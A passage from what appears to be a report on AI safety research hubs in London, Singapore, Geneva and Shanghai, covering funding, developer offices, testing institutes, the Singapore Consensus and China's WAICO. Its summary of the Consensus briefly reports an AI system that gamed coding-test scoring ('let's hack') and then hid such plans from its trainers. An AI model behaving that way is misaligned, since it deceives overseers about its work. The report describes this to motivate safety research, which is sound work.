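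LISA has depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that also provided seed money for the Horizon fellowships in Washington. The first of its published grants to LISA, apparently made in November 2023, was £640,000 ($821,248) over two years for the co-working space. Some time before July 2024, LISA received $237,000 for general support from Open Philanthropy's separate budget for AI risks. Open Philanthropy gave a further £563,600 ($739,105) in July 2024. The largest grant, of £1,268,000 ($1,647,005), followed in March 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025). These appear to be four separate grants, because the amounts differ and the two later descriptions refer to earlier support. They total $3,444,358.

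That sum is small compared with the institute's budget. It would pay about 18 of the institute's best-paid technical staff for one year, and it helped to house several organisations and at least five training programmes for much longer than that.

### The developers expand

Britain approached Anthropic in early 2026, after the company's dispute with the Pentagon, about a larger office and a second stock-market listing. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, promised a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment" in a letter a week after Trump had called the people running Anthropic "left wing nutjobs". In April the company announced its 800-person site in the Knowledge Quarter. Quinn, in *Anthropic Announces Major UK Expansion*, took this as a sign that the government's efforts were paying off.

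Anthropic may well have been looking for an office before the officials called, despite the suggestive timing, because companies seldom find and lease space for 800 people in a few weeks. It had already signed a memorandum with the British government in February 2025, on the day the institute changed its name, and DSIT later chose it to build an assistant that helps people use government services, starting with jobseekers. Anthropic says its London office has a growing team of AI researchers, as well as sales and policy staff.

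In the same week of April, OpenAI announced its first permanent London office, with room for 544 people, and said it wanted London to be its largest research hub outside the United States. It also paused Stargate UK, a large infrastructure project, citing energy costs and Britain's emerging AI rules. The pause matters little to safety researchers, who mostly need desks and remote access to computers. But it suggests that OpenAI's "long-term commitment" to Britain depends on conditions a government can change.

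Together the two offices will have room for 1,344 people. If a tenth of them worked on safety, the offices would have about as many safety staff as the institute has technical staff. The companies might then become London's anchor, and the institute would have to compete for staff with two rich employers nearby.

Both companies have since deepened their ties with the government. In October 2026 they promised a new state laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The laboratory will apply AI to detecting biological threats. The same package gave the institute an extra £120 million, nearly two years' funding at its existing rate. The British state now tests the companies' models, buys their products and benefits from their support. DSIT, for example, buys Anthropic's assistant and runs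 the institute that looks for faults in Anthropic's models. A critical result is therefore more awkward for the department than it was in 2023, though none of this proves that anyone has softened a finding.

### Testing without legal powers

The institute has no regulatory power, so it depends on developers to let it test their models. Developers do not tell its researchers how they train their leading models. A developer that disliked a result could delay access to its next model or restrict what the testers may examine. The American government could also end a British tester's access, even if the developer wanted it to continue, with an order like the one it gave Anthropic in June, which shut foreign users out of two models. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported in October that the institute had "once again" received major American models before release, which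 suggests there may have been a gap in access.

The best reply to this objection comes from Brussels, where the EU AI Office had a legal right to request access to frontier models but still struggled to get Mythos. The British institute had no such right, yet it published its test of Mythos within a week of the announcement. For now, developers seem more willing to open their models to a skilled tester without legal powers than to a regulator. That may be partly because such a tester can't fine them, in which case the institute could lose some of its access if Parliament gave it the power to punish. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) proposes making the institute the regulator, and the main risk of doing so is this loss of access.

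Voluntary access also covers too little. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. In November 2026 the institute warned the prime minister that governments could therefore learn late what AI can do, Inc. Russia reported. Much of the evidence in that warning came from the developers' own measurements. A tester who depends on a company for both the model and the facts about how it was built is unlikely to notice what the company leaves out.

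Successive British governments have promised an AI law without passing one. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and that July's King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, included a weaker version of the pledge. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* criticised the continued lack of a bill or consultation 20 months later. There was still no law in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, and the government had also rejected an emergency "kill switch".

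That month Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The non-profit ControlAI drafted the bill, which defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can override or evade the authorities (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* gives the wording). The bill had no government support, and such bills rarely become law. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his announcement contained no new power, no timetable and no duty on developers.

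The delay has a commercial reason. Khan's letter offered Anthropic light regulation, and OpenAI gave regulation as one reason for pausing Stargate UK. Ministers who want both the offices and a strict law may fear that the law would drive the offices away. But the companies would still have to follow the EU's rules to sell there, and Anthropic gave customers and talent as its reasons for expanding in London, so the government may be giving up more than it needs to.

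### Dependence on a few budgets

London's safety work depends on a few funders. The government pays for the institute, which also gives grants to outside researchers, including through its Alignment Project. Open Philanthropy has paid for much of LISA. If the government cut the institute's budget or Open Philanthropy stopped funding LISA, organisations that rely on the staff and premises of either would also suffer.

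So far the public money has been more secure than the American equivalent. A Conservative prime minister founded the institute, Labour kept it after winning power in 2024, and Andy Burnham's government increased its funding within months of taking office in July 2026. The trade association techUK had lobbied for the increase, and its *Budget Bytes* calls the institute a real source of expertise and influence. LISA has less financial protection. It charges long-term residents but promised not to turn away good researchers who can't pay.

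Living costs are harder to offset. The institute allows staff to work from government offices in cities including Bristol, Edinburgh and Salford, where a public salary can go further. But staff who do so miss the chance conversations that were supposed to justify paying London rents.

### Burnham and the G20

Britain will lead the G20 in 2027, and in September 2026 Burnham said it could use the position to broker a worldwide agreement on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he argued Britain could be an "honest broker" because it has the institute's expertise and good relations with the EU, the United States and China.

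The plan became more definite on 30 November, after a cyberattack disrupted the department that pays benefits and pensions. The institute's directors had written to Burnham about AI systems that might soon build their successors with little human involvement (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They thought AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to control it, though they were "highly uncertain" (quoted in the Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee and asked the institute to publish it.

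Here the testers clearly had the prime minister's attention, and the public could read their advice. The American centre had neither advantage in June, when Washington restricted Fable and Mythos. Being inside government evidently helps more when the prime minister wants to listen. But Burnham came to the subject late. Tom Ough, whose UnHerd article is cited in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it had taken both the letter and the cyberattack to get his full attention.

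Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four parts: human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and use of AI for the public good. The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and to offer its expertise to other countries. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says Burnham has asked the companies to be transparent and responsible. The standards will be voluntary, so at first Britain would be asking other countries to adopt rules that it does not itself impose on developers.

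The larger difficulty is that US companies build most of the models concerned, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Ough argued that Britain could gain leverage by building on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and by greatly expanding its data centres. If he is right, a good testing institute can get others to listen to Britain but won't give it much bargaining power. The leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait until then to act.

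## Singapore and Geneva: neutral meeting places

American and Chinese developers build most of the strongest AI models, and a dangerous flaw in one country's models could hurt people in both. If a laboratory in Shanghai found a reliable way to stop a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon, it would have good reason to share the method with its American rivals, because a pandemic would spread to China too. But its researchers might struggle to get American visas, and Americans who visited Shanghai might have to explain the trip to their security officials. Both groups could meet more easily in a third country.

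*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls such subjects "areas of mutual interest" and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share even though they compete. Some safety work may be too sensitive to share. A country gains by warning others that a new system could help criminals anywhere, but it might want to keep secret a method for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model.

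Singapore, which has no frontier developer and a small home market, also benefits from hosting. Tan Kiat How, its senior minister of state for digital development, says Singapore became an international financial centre because foreign companies and investors could operate there with confidence, and he wants it to do the same for AI (The Straits Times, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). Hosting also lets Singapore's own researchers and officials take part in the meetings, which a country of six million people could not count on if the large powers met elsewhere.

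Geneva's claim to be a neutral meeting place is older than Singapore's. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met there in 1985, during one of the most dangerous phases of the Cold War. They reached no major agreement, but *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva* (Komaitis, 2026) argues that the meeting mattered because the two sides started talking before they trusted each other.

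### Singapore's institute and its researchers

In 2024, Singapore made an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, its AI safety institute. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, handles policy and relations with other countries. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, the centre has a S$50 million grant that began in October 2022. The grant also pays for other work, such as letting businesses try out technology for sharing data. Even if all of it went to AI safety, it would be less than half of the British institute's budget for one year.

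The institute has used that money to specialise in testing models in languages other than English. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Malay. The institute has translated safety tests with its Japanese counterpart, and it worked with Canada's to check whether AI models that grade other models' answers are consistent across languages. It worked with South Korea's to study whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, leak private data during routine work. It also studies emotional dependency on chatbots. Multilingual testing is a sensible choice for a small institute because few others do it and much of the work does not require access to unreleased models.

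IMDA also runs regional events. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, its officials describe a challenge in which people from Southeast Asian countries, China, India, Japan and South Korea tested models against regional languages and values. In October 2026 the government released a starter kit that companies can use to test their AI agents. The kit covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes, according to Chee (2026) in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*.

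Outside government, Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore works on AI safety and helped to steer the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus. Luke Ong of Nanyang helped to steer both editions. Singapore Management University and the Singapore University of Technology and Design also contributed researchers in 2026. FAR.AI, the American non-profit that opened an office in the city that summer, already had research ties with the National University of Singapore. It had also worked with Singapore's Cyber Security Agency on a discussion paper about securing AI agents, according to FutureCIO's *FAR.AI opens first international office in Singapore* (2026).

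Singapore also has a local community group, the Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH). Three people from SASH contributed to the 2026 Consensus, as did Clement Neo, who runs a small research organization connected with it. The same names recur in these lists, which suggests that the people involved draw on one another and that there are not many of them. Singapore probably counts as a hub by this report's definition, though a small one.

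### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, Singapore's government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on what AI safety researchers should work on. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft sent staff. Researchers came from China's Tsinghua University, Chinese Academy of Sciences and Shanghai AI Laboratory. AI testers from institutes in Britain, Japan, South Korea and France and an official from the EU AI Office also took part. The list of contributors includes nobody from the US federal government, and the only American official listed worked for New York City.

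A committee of eight prepared the first draft. Five members worked at North American universities and institutes, two at Tsinghua and one in Singapore. They started from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence backed by 33 governments, and from research agendas already published by bodies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's institute. The participants then commented in writing and in person, and the drafters revised the text several times, aiming to keep the points that had broad agreement. Two of the five writing coordinators were IMDA officials, so the host helped shape the text.

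Song and colleagues sort the research into three areas:

- Risk assessment means finding out how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. In an "uplift study", for example, researchers ask people to plan something like a cyberattack, some with an AI system and some without, and measure how much the system helped.
- Development means building systems that do what their designers intended. One AI system found weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the problems. When its developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them. Researchers therefore need better ways to specify what they want and to check that they got it.
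- Control means monitoring systems after release and stepping in when something goes wrong. One priority is "scalable oversight", in which less capable AI systems supervise more capable ones that people can no longer check unaided.

Few safety researchers would object to any of this, partly because the drafters left out policy research, where disagreement was most likely, and contributors spoke only for themselves. A Google DeepMind researcher's name on the list does not commit Google to anything. Most of the ideas were already in print, but at the conference Chinese and American researchers put their names to the same definitions and the same list of problems, and met the people they would need to call if one of those problems became urgent.

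It is harder to say how much Singapore's neutrality contributed to the turnout. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had opened in the city two days earlier, so many of the participants had a reason to be there anyway. FAR.AI had also taken advantage of the conference by holding its *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025*, with more than 40 presentations, the day before ICLR.

The second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, is therefore better evidence. It ran just before the government's own technology summit, but it did not coincide with ICLR, and more than 100 people from 13 countries still took part. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Chinese companies are an important addition because the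 Chinese contributors in 2025 came mainly from universities and state-backed laboratories. Four of the 14 members of the new steering committee worked at Chinese institutions.

The new edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. It covers work such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and patching critical software faster. A companion report gives ten principles for managing AI agents, including "least privilege", which means giving an agent access only to what its task requires. These principles are closer to practical advice than anything in the first edition, and companies on both sides have commercial reasons to want them, since customers won't buy agents they don't trust.

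### Forty new offices

More than 40 AI companies opened or announced an office in Singapore in 2026, according to a Bloomberg count published in The Business Times article *Singapore courts AI firms in edge over its rival Hong Kong*. Almost half were American, about a fifth were European, and a much smaller share were Chinese. The Economic Development Board gives each newcomer an account manager, who helps it find lawyers and recruiters and introduces it to regulators, banks and state agencies. Sujith Abraham, who runs AI start-up Sierra's Asia-Pacific business, said this could have taken years without the board's help.

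Singapore can start courting AI companies early. After the French developer Mistral released a language model in 2023, a senior official from Singapore's defence ministry called the company. About three days later, some of the ministry's most senior people visited its Paris office, which was then about twice the size of a hotel room. Mistral opened in Singapore in November 2026 and plans to double its headcount to about 200.

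Very little of this is safety work. Mistral's research there will be on manufacturing, robotics and AI for governments. OpenAI has committed more than S$300 million to Singapore, but the centrepiece is an applied AI laboratory, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*. The government's announcements that May also included parcel-delivery robots and an Nvidia laboratory for AI in manufacturing (Infocomm Media Development Authority, *Singapore Deepens AI Ecosystem with Global Collaborators to Accelerate Real-World Deployment*, 2026). Singapore's public research money may do more for safety. The government has committed S$1 billion to AI research, and Malay Mail (2026) reported that "responsible AI" is one of its four priorities, though that term is broad.

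Anthropic looks like the exception, because its office came with a safety agreement, signed in October 2026. Besides holding technical exchanges on testing, the company plans to share research and data with the government and advise it on writing AI rules, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic opens office in Singapore, partners with government on AI safety*. Anthropic has worked with Singaporean institutions since 2023 to look for harmful outputs in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil, and in the week of the signing it helped the institute train local experts to test models.

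Five of the office's first 12 advertised jobs were in sales, and most of the others were in finance. The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore* mentions only one research post, for an economist. Chris Ciauri, who manages Anthropic's international business, said the company had no plans at present to bring research to Singapore, though this could change. So the safety work is real, but for now the people who do it will mostly visit or call in. The agreement also gives Singapore no priority access to models before their commercial release.

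Singapore's government and Anthropic differ on how quickly AI companies should disclose incidents. K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, asked the companies for "full transparency immediately" after incidents, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*. Anthropic's regional policy head promised to tell governments "as quickly as we responsibly can", which leaves the company to decide what is responsible.

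Singapore also has a financial stake in Anthropic through its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, which led a US$30 billion investment round in the company in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*. The government therefore profits when Anthropic does well, even though it wants to be neutral ground for American and Chinese developers. This hardly matters while Singapore only hosts meetings, but it would matter more if Singapore acted as a referee between the developers.

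### Checking an agreement to slow down

Zac Richardson and Miro Plueckebaum, who works at SASH, proposed something close to that in a September 2026 Business Times article, *Pacing AI development is possible. How can Singapore contribute to this?* They were replying to Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had called for developers to pace their progress and let outside auditors work inside their companies. Richardson and Plueckebaum welcomed the auditors but thought that self-policing could not resolve the conflict between safety and profit. They argued that the world can coordinate the pace of AI development if it first creates methods all sides trust for verifying agreements. They want Singapore to bring the parties together and serve as a test site.

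The problem is familiar from arms control. A company that slows down AI development loses ground unless its rivals slow down too, and it will not take their word for it. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre could check, but would also see things China wants to keep secret, and a Chinese inspector in an American data centre would raise the same problem. Bengio and colleagues' research priorities include hardware that could let a company or a state prove it is keeping a commitment without revealing proprietary information. For example, a chip might keep a sealed record of how much computing it has done for a training run, so that an inspector could read the total without seeing the model.

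Both sides would need to believe that nobody could tamper with such a chip, and a third country could help test this. Singapore could put the hardware in a data centre and invite American and Chinese engineers to try to cheat it. Neither side would have to let the other into its own facilities, and the results would be harder to dismiss as the other side's propaganda.

The technology still needs research, and although Singapore can host tests of it, the country's neutrality won't make it work. Another problem is that US authorities suspect smugglers are moving advanced Nvidia chips to China through Southeast Asia, and they have been investigating a former executive of Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. Singapore's government has replied that it will facilitate American checks and act firmly against companies that break local law. But an agreement based on counting computation depends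 on knowing where the chips are, so American negotiators would presumably want to settle the smuggling issue before relying on Singapore for anything else. The proposal is most convincing as a plan for research, which could start without a treaty.

### Geneva and the UN Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and summarise the evidence on AI's benefits and risks each year, without recommending policies. They present this summary to the Dialogue, where governments discuss what to do, with companies, researchers and campaigners also present. Climate diplomacy has used this approach for decades, on the idea that governments will argue more usefully if they start from the same facts.

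The Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. AI for Good, a UN technology summit that began in 2017, took place there the same week and drew a record number of visitors, according to Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026).

Geneva's main advantage over Singapore is the diplomats who already live there. Nearly every UN member has a permanent mission in the city, similar to an embassy, whose staff already deal with telecommunications standards, trade, human rights and disarmament, all of which overlap with AI. A poor country that could not afford to send a team to Singapore for two days can send someone across town, and the same person can follow up with colleagues the week after. Non-profits have also gathered around the missions. Two of them, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the HD Centre, a mediation group, had people among the contributors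 to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Other cities are now trying to attract some of Geneva's organisations, but the missions would be much harder to move.

A week before the Dialogue, Komaitis warned delegates not to avoid discussing security just because it exposes their competing interests, but also not to let it take over the conversation. The General Assembly had already settled part of this by limiting both bodies to non-military AI. Komaitis also thought it would be a mistake to treat developing countries as prizes for the United States and China to win, when many of them are asking where they will get computing power and whether models will work in their languages. A meeting of all UN members is a better place to raise those questions than a gathering of 100 experts.

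He did not expect the Dialogue to reach a consensus on AI governance and proposed judging it by whether governments remained willing to talk, which is a low bar. The comparison with 1985 is also generous to the Dialogue, since Reagan and Gorbachev each commanded the weapons they were discussing. Most of the 163 countries at the Dialogue have no frontier developer to restrain. Their presence would make any eventual agreement more legitimate, but it can't replace the commitments withheld by the two countries with most of the developers.

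### What neutrality has survived so far

Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, is the clearest case of neutrality failing. It moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025, partly to reach foreign investors, and in December it sold itself to the American company Meta for $2 billion. In April 2026 China ordered the parties to undo the sale. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) reports that Manus was legally a Singaporean company by then, but that the Chinese authorities treated its remaining operations in China as enough reason to intervene. According to a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne, China also banned the founders from travelling and told MiroMind, another start-up that had moved out of China, not to send its talent abroad.

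Tan Yinglan, a Singapore investor, told Reuters that the move now works only if a Chinese founder has given up their Chinese passport and employs no engineers in China. The company's revenue, data and headquarters must also be outside China. Few people could meet those conditions. A Chinese safety researcher thinking of moving to Singapore could face the same pressure, particularly if they have family or colleagues in China.

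Although this is a failure of Singapore as a refuge, a meeting place only needs China to let its researchers out for two days, not for good. China can still refuse. The head of revenue at one data company told Ang that researchers at some of his Chinese customers cannot leave the country without telling the government. Any such meeting in Singapore therefore depends on China's tolerance, which might not last if conditions worsen.

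The United States has a different hold over Singapore because it can restrict access to models. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's Mythos shut out Singaporeans along with other foreigners. That same month, IMDA signed an agreement with Microsoft to explore ways of getting access to frontier models for safety testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026). Britain's institute had tested Mythos two months earlier, but it is hard to tell whether Britain's close alliance with the United States or its much larger testing staff mattered more. If the alliance mattered more, a country that insists on neutrality may have to accept getting access to models later than American allies do. Anthropic says it is working to bring its frontier models "on soil" in Singapore, presumably by running them on local servers, but an order from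 Washington would still bind the company.

Singapore's own commitments are harder to reconcile with neutrality, at least if neutrality means staying out of other countries' initiatives. In December 2025 it signed the Pax Silica declaration, a non-binding US-led initiative on AI and supply chains, alongside the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*. China has since invited it to join the World AI Cooperation Organization. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, told Parliament in September 2026 that Singapore would consider the invitation alongside its other international commitments, according to CNA's summary, *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). She added that the Association of Southeast Asian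 Nations had no common position on either initiative.

Later that month Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the EU in the Finnish-Norwegian declaration, which calls for binding international control of frontier models. Neither the United States nor China signed. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, also proposed a UN convention on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. Singapore wants both powers to feel comfortable with it as a host, but it was now publicly asking for limits that neither had accepted.

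Three days after the declaration, Tan Kiat How answered that countries don't need to regulate AI in the same way. He asked for agreement on how to evaluate models, when extra safeguards should start, how to report incidents and how to keep channels open "even when competition is intense". These proposals are milder than the declaration Singapore had just signed and close to what Chinese and American researchers had already endorsed in the Consensus. They also imply a different idea of neutrality, in which Singapore takes positions on the rules but does not side with one power against the other. By that standard, the September declaration is easier to defend than Pax Silica, which one of the two powers leads.

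Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, sees a risk that the US, China or both will come to see the city as a grey area for technology transfers and restrict it. So far, both sides have kept attending meetings there. Staff from Huawei and Alibaba contributed to the May 2026 meeting, five months after Singapore signed Pax Silica and a month after China's order on Manus. In October, three weeks after the declaration, the White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, gave a keynote speech at a conference in Singapore, arguing against handing cybersecurity to international institutions. The same day, a UN envoy described Singapore's institute as a model for other countries.

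## Shanghai: headquarters of a new intergovernmental organisation

Laos gains little from a British safety test of an American model that Laotians may not be allowed to use. It is also outside the small groups in which rich countries discuss AI rules. The UN Global Dialogue in Geneva let its government take part for two days, but did not provide trained civil servants or computing power. China's government argues that a permanent organisation, open to every country, could give governments like this a say in AI rules and practical help. Shanghai would be a sensible place for it, because many of the companies and researchers who could provide the help are already there.

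António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, spoke at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at Shanghai's AI conference in July 2026. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He didn't say that the organisation had to be based in Shanghai.

Many governments seem to want this kind of help. The UN received more than 1,500 submissions for its Geneva meeting, and *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays for the Asia Society's China centre, describes a split among them. Most non-government groups ranked safety first, but governments gave priority to "capacity building", meaning the training and facilities a country needs to use AI itself. Washington's June order against Anthropic also helps China's argument. A ministry that has downloaded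 a Chinese open-weight model can keep running it even if China later stops exporting new ones.

### From proposal to treaty

In its proposed Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, China argued that each country should decide for itself how to use AI and that AI should be a global public good. On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed an organisation to pursue these ideas. In its action plan from the same day, the government called AI an "international public good" (full text in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Ma Zhaoxu, a senior foreign ministry official, said that the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join (Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*).

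President Xi Jinping raised the idea at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in South Korea that November. By June 2026 the government was stepping up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the plan as a response to developing countries' calls to close the digital divide.

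On 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened, 29 countries signed the founding agreement, as Stan (2026) also reported from outside China in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Another eight countries signed at the end of the month: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) shows that most of these eight had their diplomats in China sign instead of sending a minister.

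The 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's land and population, according to a Chinese estimate. China accounts for a large part of that population, and India, the most populous country, has not signed.

### What the members agreed to

SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, gives the fullest account of the agreement's terms in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Any state can join the organisation. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and let non-members attend as observers, so Singapore, for example, could follow the organisation's work without signing the agreement.

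A small member's influence will depend on the voting rules and on who funds the organisation. If every member has one vote, the other 36 can outvote China. But if China provides most of the money and the Secretariat's staff, it will strongly influence which proposals reach the Council. In early August, Veronika Blablová, a researcher at a Central European institute for Asian studies, wrote that little was known about how WAICO would work or who would fund it (CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026)).

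The day after the signing, Chinese state radio reported that China wanted WAICO fully operational as soon as possible (CRI's *Cina* (2026)). But the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance after the eight later countries had signed, according to SESEC. SESEC calls all 37 signatories members, but governments usually have to ratify a treaty at home before it binds them, and SESEC's list doesn't show which have done so.

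The WAICO agreement aims to guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). However, safety is not one of the three work priorities that SESEC lists. These are building capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges; matching countries that need AI with suppliers; and supporting the UN's work on AI. Ma had said in 2025 that guidelines would come first, so the emphasis seems to have moved towards practical help.

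Safety could still become part of WAICO's work through technical standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonising such standards among WAICO's main functions. A shared standard might require safety tests in every member's language, like those Singapore's institute already does in some languages, or it might cover only file formats.

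At the conference, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. He also promised AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to Caixin Global (2026). These are China's pledges, and it could have made them without WAICO. If all the training places went to WAICO's other 36 signatories, each would get fewer than 30 a year. That could make a real difference to a small ministry but would hardly be noticeable in a country as large as Indonesia. Cambodia's prime minister asked for more, including wider access to advanced models and computing power. Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office, so countries are already competing for a share of the new organisation.

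### The World AI Conference

The World AI Conference takes place in Shanghai every July. No premier attended before 2024, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), and in 2026 Xi Jinping came in person for the first time. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts 1,568 experts, including 432 foreign speakers, more than 1,100 companies, and delegations from 102 countries and international organisations. These are the organisers' own figures, but foreign specialists who attended also describe a very large event. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the US think tank New America, found thousands of visitors in the exhibition hall, many there to see humanoid robots (DigiChina's *Forum*).

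It is mainly a trade fair, but it includes a diplomatic meeting. At the close, companies and investors signed agreements for 32 projects in Shanghai worth more than 40.9 billion yuan ($6.05 billion). The city lists the fields as AI infrastructure, AI agents, robotics and AI for science. Safety is not a listed field, though some of the money may pay for safety work within the projects.

The conference does bring safety researchers together. In July 2026 Concordia AI, an organisation that studies and tests AI safety in China, held a forum there whose speakers included Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, and Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. The forum's topics included open-weight models and AI systems that improve themselves. Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, told Sixth Tone that many experts feared misuse was developing faster than society's defences.

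Participants in another session discussed how countries could cooperate on advanced AI without trusting each other. The model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies set rules to avoid collisions while remaining enemies. An AI version might give both countries the same categories for incidents and the same threshold for reporting them. An American official who received a Chinese warning about an escaped AI agent would then understand the warning, even if the two countries had completely different laws. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended, also heard several Chinese participants support an international standard for safety tests, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They doubted that the United States would keep to an agreement.

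The 2025 conference coincided with a smaller meeting in the city, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that brings together senior Chinese and Western scientists. Participants, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, signed a statement on keeping advanced systems under human control. They asked developers to provide evidence of safety before deployment and governments to agree on red lines that outsiders could verify. The statement is not binding, but it is useful evidence that some of China's leading scientists share concerns that people outside China often regard as Western.

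### What the city offers

Chinese local governments compete for AI companies with office space, faster logistics and some computing power. Graylin's contacts often described access to city and provincial leaders as the most valuable benefit. These leaders are judged by their superiors on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation, and social stability. A non-profit with eight researchers helps with hardly any of these, whereas a robotics factory helps with most, so a Shanghai official has little career reason to court the non-profit. Local governments also often want shares in the start-ups they support. Companies with plans abroad tend to resist, because foreign customers may distrust a firm that the Chinese state partly owns.

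The city does have its own governance centre, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which it launched at the 2025 conference and which is now at Fudan University. The Shanghai government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) says the centre will work on capacity building and on early versions of rules that many countries might accept. The centre's aims overlap heavily with WAICO's, and it could give WAICO's staff local researchers to work with.

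### Shanghai AI Laboratory

The city's main asset for technical safety research is Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institution that trains its own large models. Paul Triolo, one of the Asia Society essayists, thinks this experience makes the laboratory unusually good at testing. Besides checking a finished model's answers, someone who has trained one knows how to compare versions saved at different stages, examine the model's internal activity and notice when it has done well on a test because the questions were in its training data.

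The laboratory's OpenCompass system runs open and proprietary models through hundreds of tests and lets researchers repeat the comparisons on later models. It covers Chinese-language and image tasks in more depth than similar Western systems. Many of these tests measure ability, which is different from safety but affects it. For example, a model that can't write working code is little use to a hacker.

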